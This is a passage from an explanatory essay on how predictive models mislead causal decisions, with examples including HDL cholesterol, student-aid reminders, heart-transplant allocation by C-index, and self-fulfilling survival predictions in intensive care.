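A machine-learning team can make the HDL mistake with any feature. Suppose the team trains a model to predict heart attacks and asks which inputs matter most. It can read the coefficients of a linear model, or use permutation importance or SHAP values for a more complex one. Permutation importance measures how much the prediction error rises when an analyst shuffles one column of the data. SHAP values split the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction into a contribution from each feature. To calculate them, a program adds the person's features one at a time in every possible order, fills in the missing ones with values from other people, and averages how much each feature changes the prediction. HDL would probably rank as important on all of these measures, because the model uses it to make predictions.

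In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) show that a model can rely on features that have no real relationship to the outcome. They trained a model on 20 columns of random numbers to predict another column of random numbers. The model overfitted, finding patterns that existed only in its small training set. SHAP correctly showed which columns the model relied on, while permutation importance on new data correctly showed that all the columns were useless for prediction.

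That second check catches patterns that are only noise, but a real correlation passes it. In the town with the cigarette lighters, shuffling the lighter column would also make the cancer predictions worse on new data. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, note that "explanation" in this field generally means "how a model works, not how the world works".

As with vaccination in the flu model, even the sign of a feature's contribution can depend on the other inputs. Here is an invented example with 2,000 people:

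| Group | People | Heart attacks | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High HDL, low triglycerides | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| High HDL, high triglycerides | 200 | 22 | 11% |
| Low HDL, low triglycerides | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| Low HDL, high triglycerides | 800 | 80 | 10% |

Of the 1,000 people with high HDL, 62 have heart attacks, compared with 88 of the 1,000 with low HDL. A linear model with HDL as its only input therefore gives high HDL a coefficient of −2.6 percentage points. If we add triglycerides to the model, that coefficient becomes +1 point, because at either level of triglycerides the people with high HDL have slightly more heart attacks. High triglycerides add 6 points. The SHAP values for HDL also change sign. For a person with high HDL, HDL contributes −1.3 points to the first model's prediction and +0.5 to the second's, measured from the average risk of 7.5%.

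Both models describe the records correctly, and the second predicts better. But the effect of a drug that gave everybody high HDL depends on what causes what, and the same table fits three possibilities. If triglycerides affect HDL and there is no other confounding, the second model is right, and risk would rise by one percentage point for people who now have low HDL. If HDL affects triglycerides instead, much of its benefit comes from lowering them. The second model leaves out that benefit because it holds triglycerides fixed, so the first model's −2.6 points is the full effect. If some unrecorded cause affects HDL, triglycerides and risk, raising HDL might do nothing.

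Epidemiologists call one version of this mistake the Table 2 fallacy, after the table in which medical papers usually list their adjusted coefficients. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, explain that readers take each number in such a table as the independent effect of its variable. But adjustments that suit one variable can be wrong for another. A study of how smoking affects mortality should adjust for age, for example, but adjusting for smoking might be a mistake when studying alcohol, if drinking leads people to smoke and smoking then kills them. Because a single model uses the same adjustments for every variable, its coefficients can't all be read as effects without an argument about what causes what.

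### Which associations are worth an experiment

Coefficients and SHAP values can still be useful to scientists. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo defend exploratory models as a source of hypotheses, especially when a disease is new. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, such models gave doctors quick indications of which patients became severely ill. The reviewers suggest following up an association that persists under different adjustments with a study designed to estimate a causal effect.

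That filter is sensible but weak, because HDL would have passed it. The association persisted in patients on statins, and there was a plausible mechanism. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* also recounts that blocking CETP prevented artery disease in rabbits. Pfizer had good reason to run a trial, but it would have been a mistake to prescribe the drug widely because it improved a number in the risk score.

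We can be more confident in a hypothesis if it also passes a test with different weaknesses, such as a comparison of inherited variants. Brody and colleagues cite evidence that drug targets with genetic support are more than twice as likely to lead to an approved drug. The large genetic study of HDL appeared more than five years after ILLUMINATE stopped. If researchers had had its results in 2004, they could have seen a warning without exposing any patients to torcetrapib. It also helps to test an intervention that changes little besides the feature, so that researchers can learn about the feature itself from the trial's result. Dalcetrapib came closer to this than torcetrapib did.

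Genetic evidence for a drug target can still mislead. Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a particle similar to LDL whose level in the blood depends largely on genes. Of the ten variants on Voight and colleagues' LDL list, the one that raises Lp(a) had by far the largest effect, a 72% higher risk of a heart attack. In the first large outcome trial of a drug aimed at Lp(a), 8,323 patients with cardiovascular disease took pelacarsen or a placebo. The drug lowered Lp(a) by an average of 78%, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026). However, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell, 2026) reports that it didn't significantly reduce cardiovascular events. One possible explanation is that the patients started the drug too late for it to help much. Inherited variants act from conception, whereas these patients already had cardiovascular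 disease.

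## Student-aid reminders: choosing people by risk or by benefit

The Camden trial provided no evidence that the people at highest risk gain most from help. But the programme had no detectable effect on readmissions overall, so we can learn little from it about how to distribute help that works. An experiment with student-aid reminders is more informative, because the reminders worked and the researchers could check which students they helped.

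### The experiment

American students have to renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018 the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural design organisation, tested whether reminders would get more community college students to renew by the priority deadline of 30 June. The students in the test hadn't yet renewed in February. All of them received their college's usual emails, and a random group was also sent text messages and more emails. These messages told them, for example, that they could reuse last year's tax information, or where on campus they could get help with the form.

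Athey, Keleher and Spiess analysed results for more than 53,000 students in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2024; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2025). In 2017, 37% of students without the extra reminders filed on time, compared with 43% of those with them, a difference of 6.4 percentage points. In 2018, the rates were 38% and 50%, a difference of 12.1 points. Both effects are many times larger than their standard errors (0.6 and 0.7 points).

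Filing on time is itself a proxy label, because students can still apply after the priority deadline. The university presumably cares about whether they get their aid and stay in college. Athey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which text messages about the same form increased retention in the second year of college by 14%, which gives some reason to expect an effect on this too. But the students whose on-time filing responds most to a reminder aren't necessarily the ones it keeps in college.

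### Choosing half the students

Suppose the university could remind only half of its students. The half least likely to file seem to need reminders most. A model can find them without an experiment, because it only has to predict who files without extra reminders. Athey and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to make this prediction from the control group. The university could instead use the same predictions to remind the half most likely to file.

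An alternative is to estimate each student's benefit, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], directly from the experiment. The researchers did this with a causal forest of 3,000 trees. Each tree takes a random sample of students and splits them by characteristics such as age, grades and credits earned, choosing splits that make the estimated effect of the reminders differ most between the groups. To estimate the effect for a new student, the program gives most weight to the students who often land in the same group as that student. It then subtracts the filing rate of those who got no reminders from the filing rate of those who did.

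Athey and colleagues came to prefer a compromise rule. It starts with the random forest's prediction of how likely a student is to file without a reminder, and assumes that reminders multiply every student's odds of filing by the same number. The experiment is then needed mainly to estimate that number.

The university didn't use any of these rules, but random assignment lets researchers work out what would have happened if it had. If a rule would select 5,000 out of 10,000 students, about 2,500 of those 5,000 received reminders in the experiment anyway, and about 2,500 of the other 5,000 received none. The filing rates of these two groups show how the rule would have performed. To test the rules on held-out students, the researchers divided the students into ten parts and ranked the students in each part with a model trained on the other nine. They used only the 2017 data because just 14%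 of the students in 2018 were in the control group.

| Who gets reminders | Extra students filing on time, per 10,000 | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 690 | 100% |
| The half least likely to file | about 200 | about 29% |
| A random half | 345 | 50% |
| The half with the largest effects according to the causal forest | 470 | 68% |
| The half most likely to file | about 490 | about 71% |
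| The half with the largest effects according to the constant-odds model | about 520 | about 75% |

The full gain here is 6.9 points rather than 6.4 because the researchers adjusted for differences between students to make the estimate more precise. The figure for the most likely filers follows by subtraction, since the two halves make up all the students.

Reminding the students least likely to file was much worse than choosing at random. The figures imply that a reminder raised the chance of filing by about 4 points on average in the half less likely to file and by about 10 in the half more likely to. The order of the last three rules is less certain. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the causal forest's share (60% to 77%) overlaps with the one for the constant-odds model (67% to 84%).

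The best policy in the table is to remind everybody. Texts and emails are cheap, and there was no evidence that they put any students off filing. Athey and colleagues accept that targeting therefore has limited value here, mainly in sparing some students messages that would do little for them. The choice of rule matters more when each place is expensive, for example when it takes up months of a nurse's time.

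### Why the least likely filers gained least

Suppose a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of filing by 1.35. A student with a 50% chance has odds of 1, which the reminder raises to 1.35. That corresponds to a chance of 57.4%, a gain of 7.4 points. A student with a 5% chance gains only 1.6 points, and one with a 90% chance gains 2.4. In general, if the chance of filing without a reminder is p and the reminder multiplies the odds by k,

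gain = p(1 − p)(k − 1) / (1 + (k − 1)p)

The factor p(1 − p) makes the gain small when p is close to 0 or 1. With k = 1.35, the gain peaks at 7.5 points when p is about 46%.

One interpretation is that students weigh the value of applying against the hassle, and a reminder makes applying seem slightly more worthwhile. That would change the decision only for students who were already close to applying. Some of the others had much bigger obstacles. Nearly a third of the students in the 2017 experiment weren't enrolled that spring, and reminders had a smaller effect on them. A text message about tax information is unlikely to do much for somebody who has left college and doesn't expect to return.

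A university might still want to remind the least likely filers first because it thinks they need the money more. With the numbers above, reminding a student with a 5% chance instead of one with a 50% chance would make sense only if the university valued the first student's on-time application at least about four and a half times as highly as the second's. Athey and colleagues suggest that planners could build such weights into the rule. Planners could also take the small effects as a sign that these students need a different kind of help, which seems the better response if the aim is to get them their aid.

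The same formula shows why choosing by risk often works in medicine. Suppose a drug reduces the odds of a heart attack by a quarter. It lowers a 5% risk by 1.2 percentage points and a 20% risk by 4.2, and the benefit keeps growing with risk up to about 54%. Few patients have a risk that high, so those at the highest risk benefit most. But a student with a 5% chance of filing has a 95% risk of missing the deadline, far beyond the peak. If the effect on the odds is the same for everyone, risk is a good guide to benefit when the bad outcome is fairly rare, but not when it is nearly certain.

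### Customers and patients

Businesses face the same choice when they try to stop customers from leaving. Many predict which customers are most likely to leave and make them a special offer. Athey and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ascarza, *Retention Futility*, as an early direct comparison between choosing customers by their predicted risk of leaving and choosing them by the estimated effect of the retention programme. Choosing by risk did considerably worse, and later marketing studies have found much the same. One reason may be the same arithmetic that applied to the reminders. An offer that cuts the odds of leaving by a quarter keeps 1.6 more of every 100 customers who have a 95% chance of leaving, but 7.1 more of every 100 who have a 50% chance.

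*Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach in blood pressure management* (Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa, 2023) reported an even larger advantage for choosing by benefit. It combined two randomised trials with 10,672 participants, whose doctors aimed for a systolic pressure below either 120 or 140 mm Hg. Within three years, 7.7% of people with the lower target and 9.3% of those with the higher target had a heart attack, a stroke or another serious cardiovascular event.

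The researchers compared two ways to decide who should get the lower target. Choosing everyone with a pressure of at least 130 prevented 1.65 events per 100 people treated, about the same as treating everybody in the trials. Choosing everyone for whom a causal forest estimated a benefit above zero prevented 9.36 per 100.

The second number is hard to believe. The causal forest selected 8,563 people, 80% of the participants. The average benefit across all participants was only about 1.6 events per 100, so if the selected 80% had a benefit of 9.36, the lower target must have caused about 30 extra events per 100 among the other 20%. Yet fewer than one participant in ten had an event at all in these trials. A gap this large usually means that a model has fitted noise and that some of the same noise has got into the evaluation. The researchers say they ranked each participant with a model trained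 on other participants, which should have prevented this, so it isn't clear what went wrong. Their more general claim, that some people with high blood pressure gain little from the lower target and some with lower pressure gain a lot, could still be true, though they say future research needs to validate the approach.

Predicted risk was also of some use in these trials. When the researchers chose people with a ten-year cardiovascular risk of at least 20%, instead of choosing by blood pressure, the lower target prevented 2.23 events per 100, somewhat more than the average. Physician's Weekly describes another analysis of SPRINT, the larger of the two trials, in which people with a higher predicted risk gained more from intensive treatment. One would expect this if the treatment reduces everyone's odds by a similar proportion.

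Whether people with greater need also benefit more can depend on the outcome. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes two analyses of an experiment with Medicaid in Oregon. Coverage improved blood pressure in a group who had previously spent little or nothing on healthcare, but it reduced the risk of depression most among older people with extensive health problems. A programme that ranked people by past medical costs would miss the first group but might well include the second.

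### Decisions that need only a forecast

Some decisions need only a good prediction. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2015) argues this by contrasting a rain dance with an umbrella. Deciding whether to do a rain dance requires knowing whether dancing causes rain, but deciding whether to carry an umbrella requires knowing only how likely rain is, because it is obvious what an umbrella does and carrying one doesn't affect the weather.

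Suppose carrying an umbrella is a nuisance of 1 point and getting soaked is a nuisance of 5. Taking the umbrella then makes sense whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. A more accurate forecast leads directly to better decisions, and a randomised trial of umbrellas would add nothing.

Their medical example is hip surgery. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so someone who will soon die of another illness would go through both without living long enough to benefit. A model that predicts deaths accurately could spare such patients a pointless operation, and free places for others, without anyone having to estimate the effect of surgery on each patient.

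This argument is right under two conditions. The decision-maker must already know how good or bad the action would be for each possible outcome, and the action must not change the outcome that the model predicts. The umbrella decision meets both conditions. The hip surgery decision meets them only approximately, because an operation can kill a frail patient, but the approximation is reasonable for somebody with advanced cancer. The forecast still only identifies patients who are unlikely to benefit, and doesn't show whose pain the surgery would relieve most among those who will live for years.

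The student reminders fail the second condition because their purpose is to change whether students file. The same predictions would help a college decide how many staff to put in its financial aid office in June, because it would only need to know roughly how many students would come.

### When predicted outcomes beat estimated effects

Predicting outcomes can also help in choosing people when the action does change the outcome. The right decision depends on the effect, but a precise estimate of something related to the effect can be more useful than a very noisy estimate of the effect itself. In *Causal Classification* (2022), Fernández-Loría and Provost compared choosing people by predicted outcomes with choosing them by estimated effects, in theory and on real data. Athey and colleagues summarise the result as showing that predicted outcomes can be the better guide when the effect estimates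 are noisy.

Such estimates are noisy. Take a group of 400 similar students, half of whom received reminders, with a filing rate of around 40%. The standard error of the filing rate among the 200 without reminders is about 3.5 points. The effect of the reminders is the difference between two such rates, so its standard error is 4.9 points. Deciding which of two such groups benefits more requires comparing two effects, which raises the standard error to 6.9 points. If the true effects differ by 5 points, a researcher using these estimates would rank the two groups correctly only about three times out of four. But filing rates without reminders can easily differ by 20 points or more between groups, and a researcher with samples of this size would almost always rank those rates correctly.

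The causal forest had this problem in the student data. It detected real differences in effect but exaggerated them. Depending on the year and the method, the actual differences were about 55% to 79% as large as it estimated. The constant-odds model did better by using the predicted chance of filing, which is much easier to estimate than the effect, and assuming a simple relationship between the two.

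Part of the causal forest's difficulty may come from honesty, a common precaution against overfitting. Each tree in an honest forest uses some students to form groups and others to estimate the effects within those groups, which leaves less data for finding the groups. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) tested this on 7,500 benchmark datasets and found that using honesty by default can reduce accuracy so much that the forest would need 75% more data to match one without it. Athey and colleagues used honest forests, and the differences between their students were hard to detect, so honesty could have made their estimates less accurate.

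Predicted filing rates contained most of the information needed for a good rule. If the multiplier is anywhere near 1.35, reminders help most when a student has a roughly even chance of filing. A college that reminded the students closest to 50% might therefore have done almost as well as the preferred rule, without an experiment. But it wouldn't have known to choose those students. Before the experiment, it was just as plausible that the least likely filers would gain most, and a college that acted on that belief would have kept 29% of the gain instead of about 71%.

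So ranking students by predicted outcomes requires some evidence about how outcomes and effects are related, but much less than estimating a separate effect for every kind of student would. Comparing the average effect in the less likely half of students with that in the more likely half would have been enough to rule out the worst policy, and a smaller experiment could have made that comparison.

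The flexible approach is sometimes better. Athey and colleagues simulated students whose responses to reminders varied more or less than in the real data. With as much variation as the causal forest had estimated, the constant-odds model was better. With three times as much, the causal forest was better, though with half as many students it needed even more variation to beat the simpler model. A hybrid model that uses both kinds of estimate came close to the better of the two in most of the simulations, but on the real data it was no better than the simple one. A university should therefore estimate effects flexibly if it has a large experiment and its students' responses vary widely. If the experiment is small, modeling effects as a simple function of predicted outcomes would probably work better.

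### A more accurate model that picks the wrong patient

Even when a model is built to predict the right quantity, its average accuracy can be a poor guide to how good the resulting decisions are. For example, a hospital with one donor heart needs a model that identifies the best recipient, but the model doesn't need to rank the other candidates correctly.

*Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2026) makes this point about the concordance index, or C-index, the standard measure for models that predict how long patients will survive. The C-index is closely related to the AUC and measures how often a model correctly predicts which of two patients will live longer.

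Suppose there are 100 candidates for the heart, and the first would survive for one unit of time after a transplant, the second for two, and so on up to 100. A model ranks them all correctly except that it puts the first candidate at the top. Only 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs are in the wrong order, so the C-index is 0.98, compared with about 0.6 for existing models of survival after a heart transplant. Yet a hospital that follows this ranking gives the heart to the candidate who would survive the shortest time, and achieves only 1% of the possible survival time.

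The paper proves two general results. First, any fixed rule that selects one candidate from a model's predictions can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible survival, even when the model's C-index is arbitrarily close to 1. Second, no rule, even a randomized one, can guarantee a better expected result than picking a candidate at random.

The second result holds because a model with a high C-index can still put one candidate in completely the wrong place. Suppose one of the 100 candidates would live for decades with the new heart and the others only for days. A model could put that candidate anywhere in the ranking and still order at least 98% of pairs correctly. So for any rule that selects a candidate by rank, that candidate could be in the position the rule is least likely to select.

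These worst cases don't show that accurate models usually make bad choices. Another model for the original 100 candidates leaves the worst one at the bottom but reverses the order within each successive group of three above. It also gets exactly 99 pairs wrong and has a C-index of 0.98, but its top choice is the third-best candidate, who achieves 98% of the best possible survival. The proofs also cover only the allocation of a single organ, and assume that survival can't be negative and that the C-index is less than perfect. They show that a better C-index doesn't guarantee better allocation, but not that real hospitals do no better than a lottery.

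Zilberstein and colleagues propose judging models by the top of their rankings instead. For a single heart, their measure divides the survival of the model's first choice by that of the best candidate. The first model above scores 0.01 and the second scores 0.98. A high score guarantees a good choice more or less by definition. Training existing models with this aim raised their scores by 50% to 100% on historical records of American heart transplants.

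The paper converts this into nearly 50,000 extra years of life annually in the United States. That is roughly 4,000 transplants a year multiplied by the 12 years that a transplanted heart typically lasts, so the estimate seems to assume that doubling the score would double the life of every heart. This is very optimistic, because once the best candidate on the list has received a heart, the next heart has to go to someone else, however good the model is.

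The measure also ranks candidates by how long they would live with a new heart, E[Y(1) | X = x], rather than by how much longer they would live because of it. Suppose one patient would live for 12 years with a transplant and 10 without, while another would live for eight years with a transplant and one month without. Even a model with a perfect score would rank the first patient higher, so the heart would go to the patient who gains two years instead of the one who gains almost eight.

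## Survival predictions that make themselves true

Doctors ration donor hearts because there are too few, but they also withhold treatments that are easy to supply. If a patient seems likely to die soon anyway, the benefit may not justify the side effects. When doctors withhold treatment because a model predicted an early death, the patient may die for lack of treatment, and the prediction then looks correct.

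*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and specialists advise giving it to fewer patients. A medical centre that used to treat everybody decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. Researchers use the centre's records to train a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them.

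But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre is now treating the patients who gain least and withholding treatment from those who would gain most. The untreated patients die even sooner than before. This widens the survival gap between the two groups, so the model still separates them well.

Doctors do use prognosis this way. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, scores for small cell lung cancer such as the Manchester score are specifically meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

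### How the AUC can rise while more patients die

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients with a poor outlook and 1,000 with a good one. When it treats everyone, 40% of the first group and 70% of the second survive, and a model trained on its records predicts exactly these rates. The hospital then withholds treatment from anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 50%, and survival in the first group falls to 20%.

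| Group | Predicted survival | Survived / died before | Survived / died after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor outlook | 40% | 400 / 600 | 200 / 800 |
| Good outlook | 70% | 700 / 300 | 700 / 300 |

To find the AUC, we pair every survivor with every patient who died and count ties as half. Before the change, 700 of the 1,100 survivors (63.6%) had a good outlook and 600 of the 900 patients who died (66.7%) had a poor one. The model therefore ranks 0.636 × 0.667 = 42.4% of pairs correctly. Another 45.5% are ties, because both patients come from the same group. The AUC is

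0.424 + ½ × 0.455 = 0.65

After the change, 700 of the 900 survivors (77.8%) had a good outlook and 800 of the 1,100 patients who died (72.7%) had a poor one. Now 56.6% of pairs are in the right order and 37.4% are ties, so the AUC is

0.566 + ½ × 0.374 = 0.75

Another 200 patients have died, and by this measure the model has improved.

### The conditions of the theorem

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their main result for a simple setting. The treatment, the outcome Y and the patient characteristic X each have two possible values. Write π₀(x) for the old treatment policy, which is 1 if doctors treated patients with characteristic x and 0 if they did not. The new policy depends on the model f and a threshold λ:

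π_f(x) = 1 if f(x) > λ, and 0 otherwise

The theorem assumes that doctors used to treat either everybody or nobody, so π₀ is the same for all patients, that the new policy treats one group and not the other, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before, and harmful if a group has worse outcomes than under the old policy.

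If Y = 1 means survival, a sufficient condition for a self-fulfilling model is that treatment lowers nobody's chance of surviving:

P(Y(1) = 1 | X = x) ≥ P(Y(0) = 1 | X = x) for both values of x

(The proof also requires that some patients in each group survive and some die.) If doctors used to treat everybody, the model is harmful when the group that loses treatment was benefiting from it, meaning the inequality is strict for that group. Both conditions hold in the invented example, and they hold whenever a treatment helps everybody and a hospital stops giving it to the patients with the worst predictions.

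These conditions do not depend on how well the model predicted outcomes in the old records, so an excellent validation result does not protect against harm. The researchers also simulated many combinations of risks and treatment effects. They found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

"Harmful" here refers only to the outcome the model predicts. In the radiotherapy example, some patients might accept a slightly shorter life to avoid the side effects. If a treatment is scarce, withholding it from one patient may save another. The theorem leaves out that benefit because the group that keeps its treatment gets what it got before.

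### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A useful model can instead seem to fail because doctors act on its warnings and prevent the outcome it predicted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure does not fall dangerously low. When someone later compares the predictions with the outcomes, the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

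Suppose a second hospital has the same survival rates as the first, 40% and 70%, but has not been giving anyone the treatment. Its doctors start treating everyone with a predicted survival below 50%, and survival in that group rises to 65%. Deaths per 2,000 patients fall from 900 to 650. The AUC also falls, from 0.65 to 0.53, because the two groups now have almost the same outcomes. A manager who judged the model by its AUC would switch it off, and about 250 more of the next 2,000 patients would die.

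The AUC changes in these examples because one group's treatment changes and its outcomes move away from or towards those of the other group. Whether that is good depends on who was getting treatment before and whom the model selects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list the possibilities, which hold only under the assumptions of their theorem:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
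|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor outlook | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor outlook | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

A hospital that monitors only the AUC can't tell which row of the table describes it. Most hospitals also fit the table badly, because they have treated some patients and not others. The AUC can fall for other reasons too, such as a model that doesn't suit the local patients. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often doctors follow a model's recommendations. If they nearly always do, and the predicted events become rarer, the fall in the AUC may be a sign of success.

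### What calibration adds

Calibration is more informative in these examples. Both hospitals' models predict 40% survival for patients with a poor outlook, but 20% survive at the first hospital and 65% at the second, so both models are now badly calibrated.

The second main result of van Amsterdam and colleagues generalises this. Suppose a model is calibrated on the old records. It is still calibrated after deployment if and only if, for every x,

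π₀(x) = π_f(x), or P(Y(1) = 1 | X = x) = P(Y(0) = 1 | X = x)

A model calibrated on the old records predicts each group's old survival rate. If the same predictions are still right after deployment, using the model hasn't changed those rates. So either doctors treat each group as they did before, or the treatment makes no difference to the group's outcome.

The paper's conclusion that such a model is useless for treatment decisions is slightly too strong. If a model led doctors to stop a painful treatment that had no effect on survival, it would stay perfectly calibrated and the patients would be better off. The forecast for hip surgery in the previous section was meant to help in roughly this way. With more than two kinds of patient, gains and losses among people with the same prediction could also cancel out, which would preserve calibration. But the result does show that, contrary to a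 common expectation, staying calibrated is a sign that a model isn't working if its purpose is to improve the outcome it predicts.

The size and direction of the error can also help estimate the effect of a change in treatment. At the first hospital, survival among the patients who lost treatment is 20 points lower than predicted, which is exactly the effect of withholding it. In practice, this comparison is only as reliable as any other before-and-after comparison, because other treatments or the mix of patients may also have changed.

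### Retraining on the new records

Hospitals commonly respond to poor calibration by retraining the model on recent data. At the first hospital, the new model predicts 20% survival for patients with a poor outlook. It is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.75, so the case for withholding treatment looks stronger. The hospital continues to withhold treatment, 20% of these patients survive again, and further retraining changes nothing. As explained above, the new model is calibrated both before and after deployment because it leaves the existing, harmful policy unchanged.

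The records also lack the information needed to correct the mistake. Nobody with a poor outlook gets the treatment any more, so there are no recent data on Y(1), the outcome under treatment, for that group. If a better version of the treatment would save 60% of them, the model couldn't learn this from these records.

Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate the same loop with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their hypothetical example, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance is at least 10%, so the patient does not receive it and dies. After several years of such decisions, the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients.

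At the second hospital, retraining the model reverses the improvement in survival if doctors follow the new predictions. In the new training data, 65% of the patients with a poor outlook survive, so the retrained model puts them above the 50% threshold and no longer flags them. Doctors then stop the treatment that raised survival to 65%, and survival falls back to 40%. The next model, trained on those outcomes, flags these patients again. The same problem arose with asthma in the pneumonia data, where treatment had also improved the recorded outcomes, but here an earlier version of the model prompted the treatment.

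Researchers have studied when repeated retraining leads to stable predictions. But stability is a poor test of whether a policy helps. In the two hospitals, the harmful model's predictions stabilize immediately, while the helpful model's never do.

### Evidence from intensive care

None of the examples so far involved real patients. The best place to look for the effect is intensive care, where doctors often withdraw life support because they expect a poor outcome.

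Massad, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Association of the ICH Score With Withdrawal of Life‐Sustaining Treatment*, studied 12,426 people with bleeding in the brain, using a registry of Florida hospitals from 2013 to 2022. The ICH score runs from 0 to 6 and combines age, level of consciousness, and the size and position of the bleed. Doctors withdrew life-sustaining treatment from 12.7% of patients with scores of 0 to 2, 58.3% of those with 3 or 4, and 72.8% of those with 5 or 6. They withdrew it within 48 hours from half of the patients with scores of 5 or 6. Of the 2,129 patients who died in hospital, 73.1% had a recorded withdrawal.

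These numbers show that the score's predictions and doctors' decisions are closely linked, so anyone who tests the score against deaths is partly testing it against those decisions. They don't show that the score caused the decisions, because a patient with a high score has a severe bleed, and doctors might have withdrawn treatment without calculating a score. The registry data hint at this. Only 20% of patients with brain haemorrhage had a recorded score, and withdrawal was nearly as common among those without one (24.7%) as among those with one (27.3%), even though a tenth of those without one had no record of whether treatment was withdrawn. The comparison is rough, because doctors may have worked out a score without writing it down.

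Two other studies come closer to testing what happens when doctors delay do-not-resuscitate orders. Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose*, used records from a hospital that had introduced a package of early care for brain haemorrhage. Doctors then wrote fewer of these orders in the first 24 hours, and survival improved markedly. An analysis attributed the improvement to the fall in orders, but the comparison was observational, and the package changed other care as well. Minhas and colleagues also describe a prospective study in which doctors avoided do-not-resuscitate orders for the first five days. Fewer patients died than a prognostic score had predicted. One would expect this if the score was based on patients whose doctors gave up early, though better care in general could also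 explain it.

The evidence is mixed for coma after cardiac arrest. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, a retrospective study, found that almost all patients who died of their brain injury did so after doctors withdrew care. Doctors withdrew care from nearly all patients with a poor prognosis and limited treatment early for about a third of those whose prognosis was indeterminate.

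In a cohort of 2,391 patients, *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* classed 60% as having an uncertain outcome, because they died before anyone could tell whether they would have recovered. When doctors withdrew life support over a poor neurological prognosis, half of the withdrawals came within 76 hours of the arrest. A quarter of the patients with a good outcome took more than 91 hours to wake up, so 76 hours is early for some people. The two groups weren't equally ill, so these times can't be used to estimate how many of the patients taken off life support would have woken.

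Withdrawing treatment also makes a test's mistakes hard to see. Suppose 100 patients get a poor prognosis and ten of them would recover with continued treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from 95 of the 100, without knowing which ten these are, they will see an average of only 0.5 recoveries among the five they keep treating. A published false-positive rate of zero is therefore reassuring only if doctors kept treating enough of the patients who got a poor prognosis.

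*Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports that doctors at one centre sometimes continued life support despite poor findings, and that none of these patients made an unexpected late recovery. This is evidence against a self-fulfilling prophecy at that centre. But its doctors combined several kinds of test and usually waited at least seven days, so we can conclude little about decisions made in the first two days. The patients who stayed on life support also weren't a random sample.

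Researchers have observed that prognosis and withdrawal go together, and that most deaths in some groups follow a withdrawal. A mathematical result, supported by simulations, shows that a deployed model could harm patients without its AUC falling. None of the studies above documents a machine-learning model doing this, but a hospital that monitored only accuracy would have been unlikely to detect it.

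### A perfect prediction and a wrong conclusion

In the examples so far, the hospital follows a fixed rule. Doctors usually combine a prediction with what they already believe. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) shows that their judgement can cause the worst mistakes, even though one might hope it would prevent them.

A model that doesn't take treatment as an input might predict that a cancer patient will live for two months. If the doctor thinks the patients in the training data received very little treatment, aggressive treatment seems worth trying, but if the doctor thinks they all received the most aggressive treatment available, the prediction is a reason to avoid it. In both cases the doctor is using the prediction as evidence about how well treatment works, and the conclusion depends on a belief about how past patients were treated, though the doctor has never seen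 their records.

The paper's simplest case is exact. The outcome, where higher is better, is

Y = X + N·A + noise

X describes the patient, A is how far the dose is above or below a standard one, and N is the effect of one unit of treatment. Each unit improves the outcome by one, so N = 1. Past patients got an average of one unit more than the standard dose. The best model without treatment as an input predicts f(x) = x + 1, and it is perfectly calibrated.

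A doctor must choose between the standard dose (A = 0) and one extra unit (A = 1) for a patient with X = 1. Before seeing the model, the doctor's best guess is that the extra unit improves the outcome by one, so without the model the doctor would give it. The expected outcome would then be 2.

The model predicts 2. The doctor's only mistake is being certain that past patients got one unit less than the standard dose. If that were true, the prediction would be 1 + N × (−1), which equals 2 only if N = −1. The doctor concludes that extra treatment does harm and gives the standard dose, and the expected outcome falls to 1.

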